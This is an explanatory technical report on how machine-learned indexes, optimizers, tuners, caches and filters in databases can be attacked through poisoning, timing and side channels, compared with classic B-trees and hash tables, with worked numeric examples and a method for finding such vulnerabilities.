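# Security Risks of Machine-Learned Components in Indexes, Caches and Databases

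## What is a learned component, and what does it replace?

A learned component is a part of a software system that replaces a fixed algorithm or rule with a model fitted to data or past workload. Most research on such components concerns databases, the programs that store records and retrieve them on request. A database has several well-understood parts, including an index to locate records, an optimizer to plan how to answer a query, and a cache to keep popular data quickly accessible. Over the past decade, researchers have rebuilt nearly all of these parts around small machine-learned models, usually to gain speed or save memory.

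A learned component replaces a classic component, which does the same job without machine learning. Every database has weaknesses, so a security comparison should focus on attacks that work on the learned version but not on the classic one. *Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for a broad set of learned components and presents three working attacks: one revealed past queries, one crashed an index within seconds by filling its memory, and one let users of a shared index learn about each other's data.

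### Indexes and B-trees

Comer's 1979 survey, *The Ubiquitous B-Tree*, uses a filing cabinet to explain an index. The drawers have labels such as "A–G" and "H–R", and the folders inside are labelled with employees' names. To find a folder, a clerk reads the drawer labels, opens the right drawer and reads the folder labels. A database index is a smaller structure that directs a search of a large file to the right place in the same way. The search uses a key, which is the value that identifies a record, such as an employee number or a timestamp.

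The B-tree has dominated database indexing for many decades (Müller, Benson and Leis, *B-Trees Are Back*, 2025). Each node holds a sorted list of keys, with pointers to lower nodes before, between and after them. If a node holds the keys 42 and 81, a search for 15 follows the left pointer, a search for 60 the middle one and a search for 90 the right one. The search repeats this at each level until it finds the key or reaches the bottom. The same paper describes the common variant, the B+-tree, which keeps all records in the bottom nodes, or leaves, and uses the upper nodes only to direct the search.

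A B-tree is dependable because of how it grows. In a B-tree of order *d*, every node except the root holds between *d* and 2*d* keys. When a new key arrives at a full node, the tree splits the node and moves the middle key up to the parent. If the parent is full, it splits too. The tree gains a level only when the root splits, so all leaves stay at the same depth whatever order the keys arrive in.

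This limits lookup time. The root has at least two children and every other inner node has at least *d*, so successive levels below the root contain at least 2, 2*d*, 2*d*² nodes and so on. A tree of *n* keys therefore has a height of at most log<sub>*d*</sub>((*n* + 1)/2). In Comer's table, the worst case for an order of 50 is four disk reads, for both one million and ten million records. The height limit holds whether the keys are evenly spaced, bunched together or chosen by an attacker.

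Comer also cites a proof that no search method based only on comparing keys can do better than logarithmic time as files grow. The proof does not apply to learned indexes, because they do arithmetic on the key.

### An index as a model of the data

*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) observes that a B-tree is already a kind of model. It takes a key and predicts the record's position to within one page of the file. Any other model that predicts positions could replace it. Suppose a table holds a million records with consecutive keys starting at 1,000,000. The record with key 1,000,009 is then the tenth, and subtracting 1,000,000 from any key and adding 1 gives that record's position. A lookup in a B-tree over the same keys would still go through each level of the tree, because a B-tree doesn't use the pattern in the keys.

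Real keys are less tidy, but they often have a shape, and the cumulative distribution function (CDF) describes that shape. For a given key, the CDF is the share of stored keys that are no larger. If *F* is the CDF and *N* the number of stored keys, the position *p* of a key in the sorted array is

*p* = *F*(key) × *N*

A model that approximates *F* therefore predicts positions. A learned index uses such a model, then corrects the prediction's error with a short local search.

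A small case shows the whole procedure. Take the seven keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, which Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution*, use as an illustration. They sit in sorted order in slots 1 to 7. The simplest model is a straight line, chosen to make the average squared error as small as possible. Its slope is the covariance of keys and positions divided by the variance of the keys, about 0.1506. The line must also pass through the average key (21.71) and the average position (4), which fixes the constant at about 0.730:

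predicted position = 0.1506 × key + 0.730

| Key | True position | Predicted position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.03 | +0.03 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.39 | +0.39 |
| 13 | 3 | 2.69 | −0.31 |
| 19 | 4 | 3.59 | −0.41 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.55 | +0.55 |
| 36 | 6 | 6.15 | +0.15 |
| 39 | 7 | 6.60 | −0.40 |

To look up key 32, the index computes 5.55 and rounds to 6. Slot 6 holds 36, which is too large, so the search moves one slot left and finds 32. The predictions for the other six keys round to the correct slots. For 20, which is not in the set, the index computes 3.74 and rounds to 4. Slot 4 holds 19 and slot 5 holds 32, so 20 is absent. The line's mean squared error is about 0.13. The index stores two numbers instead of a tree's nodes and pointers.

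The local search needs a range. One way to set it is to run the finished model on every stored key and record its largest overshoot and undershoot, so that every stored key lies within those limits of its predicted position. Another way is exponential search, which checks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on slots from the predicted position until it has passed the key, then narrows the range. With either method, larger prediction errors make the search longer, and much of what an attacker can do to a learned index relies on this.

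A single line will not fit 200 million keys. Kraska and colleagues first tried one neural network on web-server timestamps, but it was too slow. The prediction alone took about 80,000 nanoseconds, compared with 300 for a B-tree. Much of that time was overhead from software built for far larger models. To reduce it, they wrote leaner code and stacked models in stages. A small model at the top makes a rough prediction of a key's position, which selects one of thousands of simple linear models below, each covering its own range of keys. If the top model places a key 40% of the way through the array, the lookup goes to the linear model 40% of the way down the list of models.

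Such a model can be faster than a tree because processors do arithmetic quickly. Kraska and colleagues estimate that searching one B-tree page takes about 50 processor cycles and narrows the search a hundredfold. A processor can do about 400 arithmetic operations in that time, and a linear model needs two. On a map dataset of about 200 million longitudes, their best learned index took 82 nanoseconds per lookup and used 1.5 megabytes, while the fastest B-tree took 265 nanoseconds and used 13 megabytes. With text keys, the learned indexes had almost no advantage, and some were slower than the tree.

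*Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) compared three learned index designs with well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets. The learned indexes outperformed the conventional ones on data that sits in memory and does not change. Indexes that accept new records must also make room for them, and how they do this becomes important later in the report.

### Other parts with learned versions

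A database query describes the desired result, and the query optimizer chooses a plan for computing it, including which table to read first, which index to use and how to combine tables. There may be thousands of possible plans, and a bad one can take hours where a good one takes seconds. A classic optimizer compares plans using hand-written formulas that estimate how much work each one requires, whereas a learned optimizer uses a model fitted to the running times of earlier queries.

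The optimizer depends on a cardinality estimator, which estimates how many records will satisfy a condition. Classic estimators keep summary counts for each column and typically treat columns as unrelated. To estimate how many customers live in Paris and in France, they multiply the share of customers in Paris by the share in France, and get a number that is much too low because the customers in Paris are already in France. Learned estimators pick up such connections from the data or from past queries.

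A database also has many settings, such as how much memory to reserve for sorting. Administrators traditionally choose them from experience and rules of thumb. A learned tuner tries different settings, measures how fast the system runs, and moves towards the better ones.

A membership filter checks whether a key might be stored, so the system can skip a slow disk read for most keys that are not. The classic version, the Bloom filter, sets a few bits in an array for each stored key. It may report a key that is not there, but it never misses one that is. The learned filter that Kraska and colleagues proposed puts a classifier in front of a small backup Bloom filter. If the classifier's score for a key is high enough, the learned filter reports the key as present. Otherwise it checks the backup, which holds the stored keys that the classifier misses. In a test on 1.7 million phishing addresses,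 this design cut memory from 2.04 to 1.31 megabytes at a 1% false positive rate.

A cache keeps copies of some items in fast memory and must remove something when it fills up. Classic caches commonly evict the item that has gone unused the longest. A learned cache instead predicts which items users will ask for again and evicts the others.

### What a wrong prediction costs

In many learned components, a prediction error wastes time or memory but leaves the answer correct. A learned index uses its prediction only as the starting point for a search. The line above put key 32 in slot 6, and the search corrected the error and returned the right record after one extra comparison. Similarly, a poor plan from a learned optimizer returns the same rows as a good plan, but later, and a poor choice by a learned cache makes a read slower. In most familiar uses of machine learning, by contrast, the prediction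 is the final output, so an image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign returns the wrong label.

In some components, a model's mistake can go uncorrected and produce a wrong result. A filter's false alarm is harmless if it only triggers a wasted disk read, but if a browser blocks pages based on the filter alone, an innocent page becomes unreachable. Models that return approximate totals or counts directly to the user also have no exact step to correct a mistake. An index can return a wrong result in some cases too. Kraska and colleagues point out that if a model's predictions do not always rise with the key, a fixed search window can give the wrong neighbour for a key that is not stored. A query for everything after a certain date could then start in the wrong place, unless the search widens its window when it hits the boundary.

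### Average case and worst case

A system's average-case performance is how well it does on the data and requests its designers expect. A worst-case guarantee is a proven limit on time or memory that holds for every input, including hostile ones. The B-tree's height limit is one such guarantee. A learned component is fast because its model has captured patterns in ordinary data, so its speed is an average-case advantage.

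In Kraska and colleagues' measurements, which involved no attacker, the best B-tree took 265 nanoseconds per lookup on map data, 260 on web timestamps and 263 on a synthetic dataset. A learned index with 10,000 second-stage models took 98, 222 and 178. The learned index was faster on all three datasets, but its lookup time varied by more than a factor of two with the distribution of the data, while the B-tree's barely changed. An attacker who can add data can change that distribution.

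The same shift happens when a learned filter replaces a Bloom filter. A Bloom filter's false-alarm rate holds for any set of queries fixed in advance. Kraska and colleagues measured the learned filter's rate on a sample of realistic queries and assumed that future queries would resemble past ones. That assumption may not hold when someone chooses queries to cause false alarms.

Classic components can be attacked too, and learned ones are not necessarily unsafe. An ordinary hash table, which scatters keys over an array, is fast only on average, and an attacker who finds many keys that land in the same slot can slow it badly. This is an algorithmic complexity attack, a denial of service in which a few chosen inputs force an algorithm into its worst-case behaviour. Classic caches and optimizers have bad cases as well. A learned index can also keep its guarantees. Kraska and colleagues describe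 a hybrid that replaces any second-stage model with a B-tree when its error passes a threshold, so the bottom of the index turns into B-trees on data that is very hard to model. Over a fixed sorted array, the slowdown from bad predictions is limited, because at worst they push the local search towards an ordinary binary search, which took about 900 nanoseconds on the web timestamps.

The PGM-index is a learned index made of straight-line segments, with a proved worst case at least as good as a B+-tree's. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* that this guarantee does not make it robust. Administrators choose the index because it usually performs far better than its worst case, and they lose that advantage if an attacker can push it towards that worst case by adding a few keys.

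### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups attacks on predictive models by whether they aim to disrupt a service, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information. In a database, a later step usually keeps a wrong prediction from changing the answer, so attackers have most to gain from disruption and from extracting information.

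Poisoning means supplying data or requests that a model will be fitted to, so that it later performs badly. Poisoning an image classifier may require access to its training set, but a learned index is trained on the keys it stores, and users add keys routinely, so an attacker may need only an account. Tampering also makes the model perform badly, but it acts from outside the system, for instance by running other work on the machine while a tuner is measuring which settings are fast.

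An adversarial input is a request crafted to cause an already trained model to make a mistake. An attacker targeting an image classifier often has to keep changes too small for a person to notice, but an adversarial database query only needs to be valid because nobody looks at it.

Membership inference means working out whether a given item was in a model's training data. When a database's model is trained on past queries, that item may be someone's search for a patient's name, and confirming that the search took place can itself be a serious leak.

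In a timing attack, the attacker infers hidden information from how long their own requests take. In the seven-key index, finding 32 takes one more comparison than finding 19. Someone who could measure that difference would learn how well the line fits near 32, and therefore a little about the nearby keys, which may belong to someone else. A side channel is an unintended observable effect, such as memory use, that reveals information to someone who cannot query the system. Security researchers often count timing as a side channel too, but for a database the practical difference is whether the attacker can send requests.

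How much the attacker knows beforehand matters as much as the method. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. The seven-key illustration comes from a white-box study, in which the attacker knows every legitimate key. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the normal interface offers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. They might know which index software a database runs, since much of it is public, but not the keys inside, or they might hold similar data from elsewhere. White-box experiments measure the worst-case damage, while NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical.

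Black-box access to a learned database component also reveals less than black-box access to an image classifier. Someone who queries a classifier sees its predictions, but a database user sees only the returned rows, not the predicted slot or the estimated result size. As Schuster and colleagues stress, the attacker therefore has to work through a layer of indirection. However, users who don't trust each other often share one learned component, so an attacker may only need to be another customer of the same database.

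## Why does a learned component add ways to attack a system?

Schuster and colleagues trace the added risk to two causes. First, fitting a model to past data creates information flows, because the data affects behaviour that other people can later observe. Second, fitting a model for good average performance makes the system less robust, because an attacker can choose inputs on which the model does badly.

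The seven-key index shows both effects. Suppose a user adds the key 200 to the existing 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the database refits the line to all eight keys. The best line is now much flatter:

predicted position = 0.0277 × key + 3.280

Key 2, which the old line placed almost exactly, now gets a prediction of 3.34, so the search starts at slot 3 and has to move two slots left. Key 39 gets a prediction of 4.36, which rounds to a slot three short of its true position. One extra key has raised the mean squared error about nineteenfold, from 0.13 to 2.46.

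A B-tree would put 200 in its last leaf. A lookup of key 2 would follow the same path as before, unless inserting 200 split nodes all the way up to the root.

### Which attacks each cause permits

The user who added 200 has slowed lookups of other people's keys, an attack called poisoning. It works because the line fits ordinary keys well but has no protection against an extreme one. The same lack of robustness permits tampering and adversarial inputs, such as a query for which a learned optimizer picks a terrible plan. These attacks mainly threaten availability, the system's ability to keep responding at a useful speed.

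Suppose the owner of key 2 times their own lookups and notices that they have become slower. The delay suggests that someone has stored a value far from the rest, even though the owner of key 2 may have no permission to read that value. Such information flows allow timing attacks, membership inference and side channels such as memory use, all of which threaten confidentiality.

Fixing one cause does not fix the other. An index can strictly limit lookup time and still leak information, because lookup times can vary within the limit. Other learned components are also vulnerable. Sato and colleagues list published attacks on learned Bloom filters, cardinality estimators, index advisors (which recommend the indexes a database should build) and sketches (compact summaries that give approximate counts).

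### Shared models and internal structure

Access rules give little protection when users share a model. The database checks permissions when it returns rows, but the model's parameters depend on all the rows. If every user had a separate index with its own model, a user could learn only about their own keys. Schuster and colleagues conclude that some leakage is inherent in any system whose learned component serves several parties.

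The harm also grows when the model shapes how the system stores its data. In the seven-key example, a bad prediction only lengthens a search. ALEX, a learned index that accepts new keys, also uses its models to place keys in arrays with deliberate gaps, and it enlarges or splits these arrays as they fill. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, inserted hostile keys into a running ALEX index and found that the slowdown came from this repeated restructuring rather than from errors in the original models. An attacker who can trigger restructuring can make the system use more memory and do more maintenance, as well as slow its searches.

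### Hash flooding

Both root causes are older than modern machine learning. A hash table computes a number called a hash from each key and uses it to choose one of many buckets. Inserting *n* keys normally takes time proportional to *n*, but if they all land in one bucket, each insertion has to scan a growing list, and the total time grows with *n*².

Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* how to force this worst case, an attack now called hash flooding. One target was Perl, a programming language with built-in hash tables. They found 46 eight-letter strings that left the hash function's internal state at zero. Any string made by joining them also hashes to zero, so joining three at a time gave 46³, or about 97,000, colliding keys.

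Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to insert 90,000 keys built to attack it, but less than 2 seconds to insert 90,000 strings that Crosby and Wallach had built to attack a different version of Perl. The choice of keys therefore caused the delay.

The attack requires that the hash function is fixed and known, that the attacker controls the keys, and that the system accepts enough of them. When these conditions are only partly met, the attack does less damage. Squid, a program that caches web pages, took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 addresses chosen for the attack, compared with 10.55 minutes for random ones. Linux allowed only 256 kilobytes for reassembling fragmented network packets, and Crosby and Wallach were unsure whether an attack within that limit would cause a noticeable slowdown.

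Their remedy was universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family when it starts, so an attacker cannot predict which keys will collide. The slowdown was moderate. With data too large for the processor's cache, one such function processed 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for a very simple insecure one.

Learned indexes have no equally simple remedy. A hash table's designer can randomise where keys go, because the table works well as long as they are spread out. But a learned index is fast because its predictions follow the stored keys, including any that an attacker has added.

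### Processor caches

A processor cache keeps copies of recently used memory close to the processor. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) reports that a read from the innermost cache takes about 0.3 nanoseconds and a read from main memory takes 50 to 150 nanoseconds. Programs running on the same processor share the cache. Memory protection stops one program from reading another's data there, but it does not fully hide which parts of the cache the other program has used.

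An attacker can fill the cache with their own data, wait for another program to run, and then measure how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads show where the other program's data replaced the attacker's.

Observing which memory a program reads can expose encryption keys. Fast software for AES, a widely used cipher, looks up values in tables, and the secret key affects which entries it reads. In the first round, each table position is a byte of the message combined with a byte of the key. Someone who knows the message and can see roughly which entry was read learns part of that key byte. Tromer and colleagues attacked Linux disk encryption this way and recovered the full key from 800 writes, with 65 milliseconds of measurements and 3 seconds of analysis. The attacker needed only permission to write to a file on the encrypted disk.

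The contents of a processor cache depend on past activity. That is enough to let information pass between programs that share it, even though the cache follows fixed rules and contains no fitted model.

### Branch predictors

A branch predictor is closer to a learned component, because it predicts from past behaviour. When a program reaches a branch, such as an "if" statement, the processor predicts the outcome from the history of that branch and others, and starts executing the code that should come next. This saves time when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong the processor has to discard the work and start again from the right place.

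In *On the Power of Simple Branch Prediction Analysis*, Acıiçmez, Koç and Seifert used a shared branch predictor to steal a secret key for RSA, a common encryption and signature scheme. Simple RSA code processes the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1, so one branch in the code depends on the key. A spy program kept running its own branches, which filled the same part of the predictor's table. Whenever the victim's branch went one way, the processor removed a spy entry to make room, and the spy's next round took longer.

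Acıiçmez and colleagues recovered 508 of the key's 512 bits from a single signing operation. This was their best result in ten attempts, on RSA code they had simplified for the test, so it shows how much a shared predictor can leak under favourable conditions.

An attacker can also train the predictor to make a particular mistake, which is a form of poisoning. *Triosecuris* (2026) describes this in the best-known form of Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. The target is a program that checks that a requested array position is valid before reading it. The attacker supplies valid positions until the predictor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies an invalid one. The processor reads the protected memory before the check finishes. It discards the result when the check fails, but the read has already changed the cache, and the attacker uses a timing attack on the cache to recover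 the secret data.

### Why standard attacks on machine learning do not carry over

Researchers have developed many attacks on image classifiers and similar models, but these often rely on access that a database user lacks. An attacker can alter a picture slightly, check the classifier's new score, and keep the changes that help. A database user sees the returned rows but not the model's predictions, and has to infer those from response times, which also vary with network delays and other users' work.

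Attackers of branch predictors also cannot read the predictor's internal state. In the attack model of *ANTMAN* (2026), a study of how to detect such attacks, the attacker shares the predictor with the victim, trains it with repeated branches, lets the victim run, and then probes it by timing.

A database user also has only indirect control over what goes into the model. An attacker can often give an image classifier the exact pixels it will process, but a database turns each query into numbers that describe, for example, which tables it involves before a learned optimizer uses it. Even if the attacker knows which numbers would cause a bad prediction, there may be no valid query that produces them. A learned cache may use the time since any user last requested an item. An attacker can reset that time by requesting the item again, but cannot undo other users' requests.

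A learned index works out each key's position itself, so the attacker also can't give the model false answers to learn from. The user who adds 200 can't claim that it belongs in slot 1. Some poisoning attacks on classifiers do supply false answers, for example by labelling pictures of stop signs as speed limit signs. In a learned index, the attacker can only change positions by adding keys. Adding 12, for instance, would move 13 and every larger key up by one slot.

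Learned tuners and many learned optimizers measure their own reward, usually the running time. A user cannot report a false time, so changing the reward requires tampering.

These obstacles make attacks harder to design, but they don't prevent them. Crosby and Wallach worked out their collisions from public source code, without seeing inside a victim's hash table. In Jue's tests on a running ALEX index, keys chosen at random often did as much damage by the end as keys chosen with full knowledge of the index's internal state. An attacker may therefore not need that knowledge, but the result also raises the question of how much of the slowdown was specific to an attack.

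### Counting only the added risk

Anyone who can send queries to a database can already overload it, for instance by asking it to combine several very large tables. A learned optimizer that picks a slow plan for the attacker's own query therefore adds little risk. It would add a lot of risk if a few queries that take little compute could make it pick slow plans for other users' queries, because a classic optimizer's hand-written formulas do not change in response to queries.

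Crosby and Wallach tested Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions. On their test machine, Bro could process about 1,200 connection requests per second, which is only about 400 kilobits per second, so a flood of arbitrary requests could already overwhelm it. With requests crafted to collide in its hash table, 16 kilobits per second made Bro drop 71% of its traffic. The weakness in the hash table therefore let an attacker do serious damage with about one twenty-fifth of the bandwidth.

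The same reasoning applies to confidentiality. B-trees also leak some information through timing, and a classic cache can reveal that someone recently requested an item. Only leakage beyond this is a risk added by the learned component. Schuster and colleagues warn that the difference is often subtle, and they base their three-step method for finding vulnerabilities on it.

Experiments also need to separate the effects of an attack from those of naturally skewed data. Jue points out that ordinary growth or a data migration can produce skewed keys that affect a learned index much as an attack does, so some of the damage earlier studies attributed to attackers may be sensitivity to the data. Jue therefore included a control with real keys, but compared ALEX with a B-tree only for keys poisoned before the index was built, not for keys inserted into a running index. A complete experiment would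 insert the attacker's keys into both structures, repeat the test with the same number of ordinary keys, and count only the extra slowdown that the hostile keys cause in the learned index.

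## How can such vulnerabilities be found systematically?

Schuster and colleagues propose a three-step method based on comparing learned components with classic ones. An analyst first finds the learned parts of a system and works out what they change, then checks which attacks on the models are possible, and finally determines whether anyone could carry out those attacks through the real system.

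Suppose several companies rent space in one database, whose optimizer relies on a learned cardinality estimator fitted to all the companies' past queries.

### Step 1: Find the models and what they change

The analyst lists every place where a model has replaced a fixed rule, then traces what goes into each model and what its output affects. In the example, every company's queries affect the estimates, the estimates affect the choice of plan, and the plan affects everyone's running times. One company's past queries can therefore change how long another company waits. A classic estimator has no such connection, because read-only queries don't change its summary counts.

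The analyst also looks for worst-case limits that the system has lost. Replacing a B-tree with a learned index may remove the B-tree's limit on height. Replacing a classic estimator with a learned one removes no such limit, because a classic estimator that treats related columns as unrelated can also be wrong by a huge factor. The new risk is that another customer can cause the error.

This step is easiest for someone who knows the system's design. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies a real malware detector that attackers could fool by changing a few bytes of a file. It points out that models are now built into tools that give no outward sign of using machine learning. An outside analyst could overlook such a model.

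### Step 2: Check what each attack needs

Each attack on a model has preconditions, and the analyst checks them one by one.

An adversarial input is possible if the attacker can get the model to process an input it handles badly. In the example, any customer can send queries, and some will probably look unlike anything in the training data.

Data leakage requires that the model was fitted to secret data and that its later behaviour depends on that data in a way someone can observe. Past queries are often secret, and running times are easy to observe, so the estimator meets both conditions.

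To poison a model, an attacker has to influence the data before the model is fitted. This is possible if the database refits the estimator every night on that day's queries. If the vendor fitted the model once, on its own data, customers can't poison it, and it can't leak their queries because they weren't in its training data. Customers could still look for adversarial inputs, and this might even be easier, because an attacker could buy a copy of the software and experiment on the same model in private.

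### Step 3: Turn an attack on the model into an attack on the system

The analyst now considers who the attacker is. A concurrent user has an account on the same system as the victim and can send queries and time the answers, so they can attempt poisoning, adversarial inputs, timing attacks and membership inference. An outsider can't query the system but may be able to run a program on the same machine, in which case they can attempt only side-channel attacks and tampering.

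An attack that works on the model may still do nothing to the system. Suppose the optimizer has to combine the records that match a query with a second table. It can look up each matching record separately, at a cost of 1 unit per record, or it can read the whole second table once, at a fixed cost of 10,000 units. Separate lookups are therefore cheaper for fewer than 10,000 records. Now suppose an attacker has made all the estimates 2.5 times too low:

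| True number of matches | Estimate | Plan the optimizer picks | Cost | Cost of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | Separate lookups | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | Separate lookups | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | Read the whole table | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The model is equally wrong in all three rows, but only the query with 20,000 matches becomes slower. Someone testing the estimator alone would report the same error in each case. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that, in security testing generally, a model's error can be irrelevant in one setting and critical in another. It therefore proposes judging an attack by whether the system fails at its task.

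The attack must also still work after code converts the queries into numbers for the model. In *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself* (Theobald, 2026), an interview, one of the method's authors wants to include this conversion in the analysis. The conversion can block an attack, but it can also have weaknesses of its own.

### What the survey covers

The first version of the study, *Learned Systems Security* (2022), applies the method to a broad set of learned systems then under development and reports many vulnerabilities.

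The table below applies the same reasoning to eight components. The entries follow from how each component works and are not the survey's findings.

| Component | What the model learns from | What a concurrent user could try | What an outsider could try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Stored keys | Insert keys that spoil predictions; time lookups to learn about nearby keys | Watch memory use as the index grows |
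| Membership filter | Stored keys and sample queries | Send queries that cause false alarms | Watch how often the system reads from disk |
| Cardinality estimator | Stored records or past queries | Run queries that distort later estimates; time queries to learn what the model has seen | Watch the machine's load for signs of a changed plan |
| Query optimizer | Running times of past queries | Steer the choice of plans; time queries to learn what others ran | Slow the machine so that good plans look bad |
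| Workload forecaster | When each kind of query arrives | Send misleading queries; detect preparations for other users' queries | Watch memory and disk use during those preparations |
| Configuration tuner | Speed under trial settings | Send unusual requests during tuning | Take up memory during tuning |
| Cache | Past requests | Make the cache evict other users' items; time reads to learn what others use | Watch traffic to slower storage |
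| Memory manager | A program's use of memory | Little, unless the program serves several users | Watch the program's memory use |

An attack can be ruled out if one of its preconditions fails. Slowing the machine, for instance, can mislead only a model that learns from measured times, as optimizers and tuners do. It can't mislead the model in a learned index, which learns the positions of keys, or an estimator that learns from record counts, because neither positions nor counts depend on the machine's speed.

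### Why sharing matters: memory managers

When a program needs memory, a memory manager decides where to put the new data. A learned memory manager might predict how long the program will need each piece of data and group pieces with similar predicted lifetimes. It can then free a whole block of memory at once.

A wrong prediction wastes memory. Suppose the manager works in blocks of 2 megabytes and puts one 64-byte item in a block of short-lived data. If the program keeps that item for hours, the manager can't hand back the block, although the item fills only 1/32,768 of it. An attacker who could cause thousands of such mistakes might use up the machine's memory.

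If a learned memory manager trains on a single program with a single user, such as a text editor on someone's laptop, that user supplies all its data and could only slow down their own editor or learn about their own behaviour. The user might open a hostile document that causes bad predictions, but nobody else can send requests and time the results. An outsider might watch the editor's memory use, but a classic memory manager also reveals this, so only the extra detail that the learned one reveals would count as added risk.

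This protection depends on how the component is used. A web server is a single program, but its memory manager learns from the requests of thousands of people, so one visitor's requests could affect how it handles the next visitor's data. An operating system that fitted a single model to all the programs on a machine would have the same problem. An analyst therefore has to look at who supplies the data in each installation, because the type of component alone doesn't show whether the protection holds.

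### Case 1: A forecaster that reveals other users' plans

A workload forecaster predicts which queries a database will receive in the next hour or day, so the database can prepare. A forecaster might ignore the values in each query, count how often each general form of query arrives, and extend the pattern into the future. If it predicts many searches on one column, the database can build a temporary index on that column and delete it when demand falls.

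An index built for queries the database expects from other users also speeds up an attacker's query, and that speedup can reveal what those users are doing. Suppose two investment firms rent access to the same table of ten million company records. The table takes up 100,000 pages on disk and has a column for each company's main supplier. One firm starts researching one supplier's customers, and its analysts search this column hundreds of times every morning. After a few days, the forecaster predicts the morning searches and the database builds an index for them.

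The other firm sends one search on the supplier column each day. Without an index, the database has to read all 100,000 pages, which takes 10 seconds at 0.1 milliseconds per page. With an index, it reads about five pages, which takes half a millisecond. When an index is added, the firm's search becomes about 20,000 times faster, a difference that is easy to see even over a slow network. By contrast, timing a learned index can require detecting one extra comparison.

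The rival now knows that someone is interested in suppliers. By searching other columns, they can find out which ones have temporary indexes and when those indexes are created and removed. A new index could reveal that a competitor has started a project, and its removal could mean that the project has ended. The rival never sees a row or a query that the access rules hide.

A fast answer reveals which column the analysts searched, but not the names they searched for or, if fifty firms share the table, which firm they work for. The forecaster also counts the rival's own searches, so a rival who checks too often may cause the database to build the index they are looking for. One search a day is unlikely to matter next to hundreds from the analysts.

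An index that an administrator builds by hand reveals similar information, because it also speeds up everyone's queries. But administrators tend to add indexes for lasting needs and keep them for months. The added risk of the learned version is that it lets someone follow other users' interests from one day to the next.

An attacker could also poison the forecaster. If the database has room for three temporary indexes, the attacker could search three unimportant columns often enough to make them look like the busiest. The database would build indexes for those, and the analysts' searches would go back to taking 10 seconds. The attacker has to send more searches than the real users do, and each search may use a lot of computing power. If that much traffic would overload the database anyway, the forecaster adds little risk. It adds more if the attacker can stop after an hour and the bad forecast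 lasts all day.

### Case 2: A tuner that learns from a disturbed machine

In the other case, the attacker doesn't need a database account. A learned tuner can choose how much of the machine's memory the database may use to hold recently read data, which is an important setting. An attacker could run a program that takes up a lot of memory while the tuner is working, so that the tuner chooses a bad setting.

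Suppose the machine has 32 gigabytes of memory and the tuner tries three values. While the tuner tests them, the attacker's program holds 20 gigabytes, which leaves 12 for everything else.

| Memory setting | Queries per second, quiet machine | Queries per second, during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 GB | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 16 GB | 5,000 | 500 |

On a quiet machine, the tuner would choose 16 gigabytes. During the attack, that setting doesn't fit in memory, so the operating system moves some of the data to disk and the database becomes very slow. The tuner therefore picks 8 gigabytes. Its measurements are accurate, and its choice is correct for the conditions during the tests. The attacker then closes the program, but the database keeps the setting and handles 3,000 queries per second instead of 5,000 until someone tunes it again.

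Any program that takes up 20 gigabytes of memory can slow a database while the program runs, even if the database has no learned tuner. With a tuner, a few minutes of interference can cause a 40% performance loss that lasts for weeks. An administrator who followed a rule of thumb, such as giving the database half the machine's memory, would have chosen 16 gigabytes whether or not the other program was running.

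The attacker has to run the program on the right machine at the right time, and the program has to be able to use that much memory. Cloud companies usually give each customer a fixed share of memory, which would block this simple version of the attack. But customers may still share other hardware, including processor caches and the connection to memory.

Ordinary interference from this hardware already leads tuners to choose poor settings. *TUNA* (Freischuetz and Kroth, 2025) measured how much performance varies in the cloud. Processors and disks were almost perfectly steady, while caches and memory varied significantly. As little as 5% noise made a tuner take 2.5 times as long to find the best settings. In up to 63.3% of cases, the settings the tuner chose as best could lose 30% or more of their performance when deployed.

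These results make the attack more plausible, because they show that small disturbances can lead a tuner to a bad choice. They also make the added harm harder to measure. If a tuner often picks poor settings without an attack, an experimenter has to show that an attacker makes it pick them more often or pick worse ones, and a victim may never realise that the cause was deliberate. Freischuetz and Kroth's remedy is to discard settings with erratic results and use a model to remove noise from the measurements. This could stop an attacker who interferes intermittently, but it may not stop one who takes the same amount of memory throughout the tuning, because no result would look erratic.

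### How reliable is the method?

An analyst has to reason through the three steps case by case, which takes an understanding of both machine learning and the system under study. A specialist in only one of these might not know that a database builds temporary indexes, or that a forecast can leak the data behind it. Two analysts could also reach different results. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same system to analyse separately, comparing their lists of vulnerabilities, and then attempting the attacks to see how many work.

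Most of the vulnerabilities in the survey were argued for but not tested. Schuster and colleagues built and tested three attacks, one on the learned query optimizer BAO and two on the learned indexes ALEX and PGM. All three worked, which is good evidence that the method can find real weaknesses. But the researchers chose which attacks to build, so we can't infer much from these results about how many of the untested attacks would work.

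An attack can also pass every check and still do little damage. Jue tested two ways of poisoning ALEX with hostile keys, both of which meet the preconditions. Keys that were already in the data when Jue built the index slowed lookups by at most 3%, which was within the noise. Keys inserted while the index was running slowed them by up to 2.8 times, which would worry an administrator.

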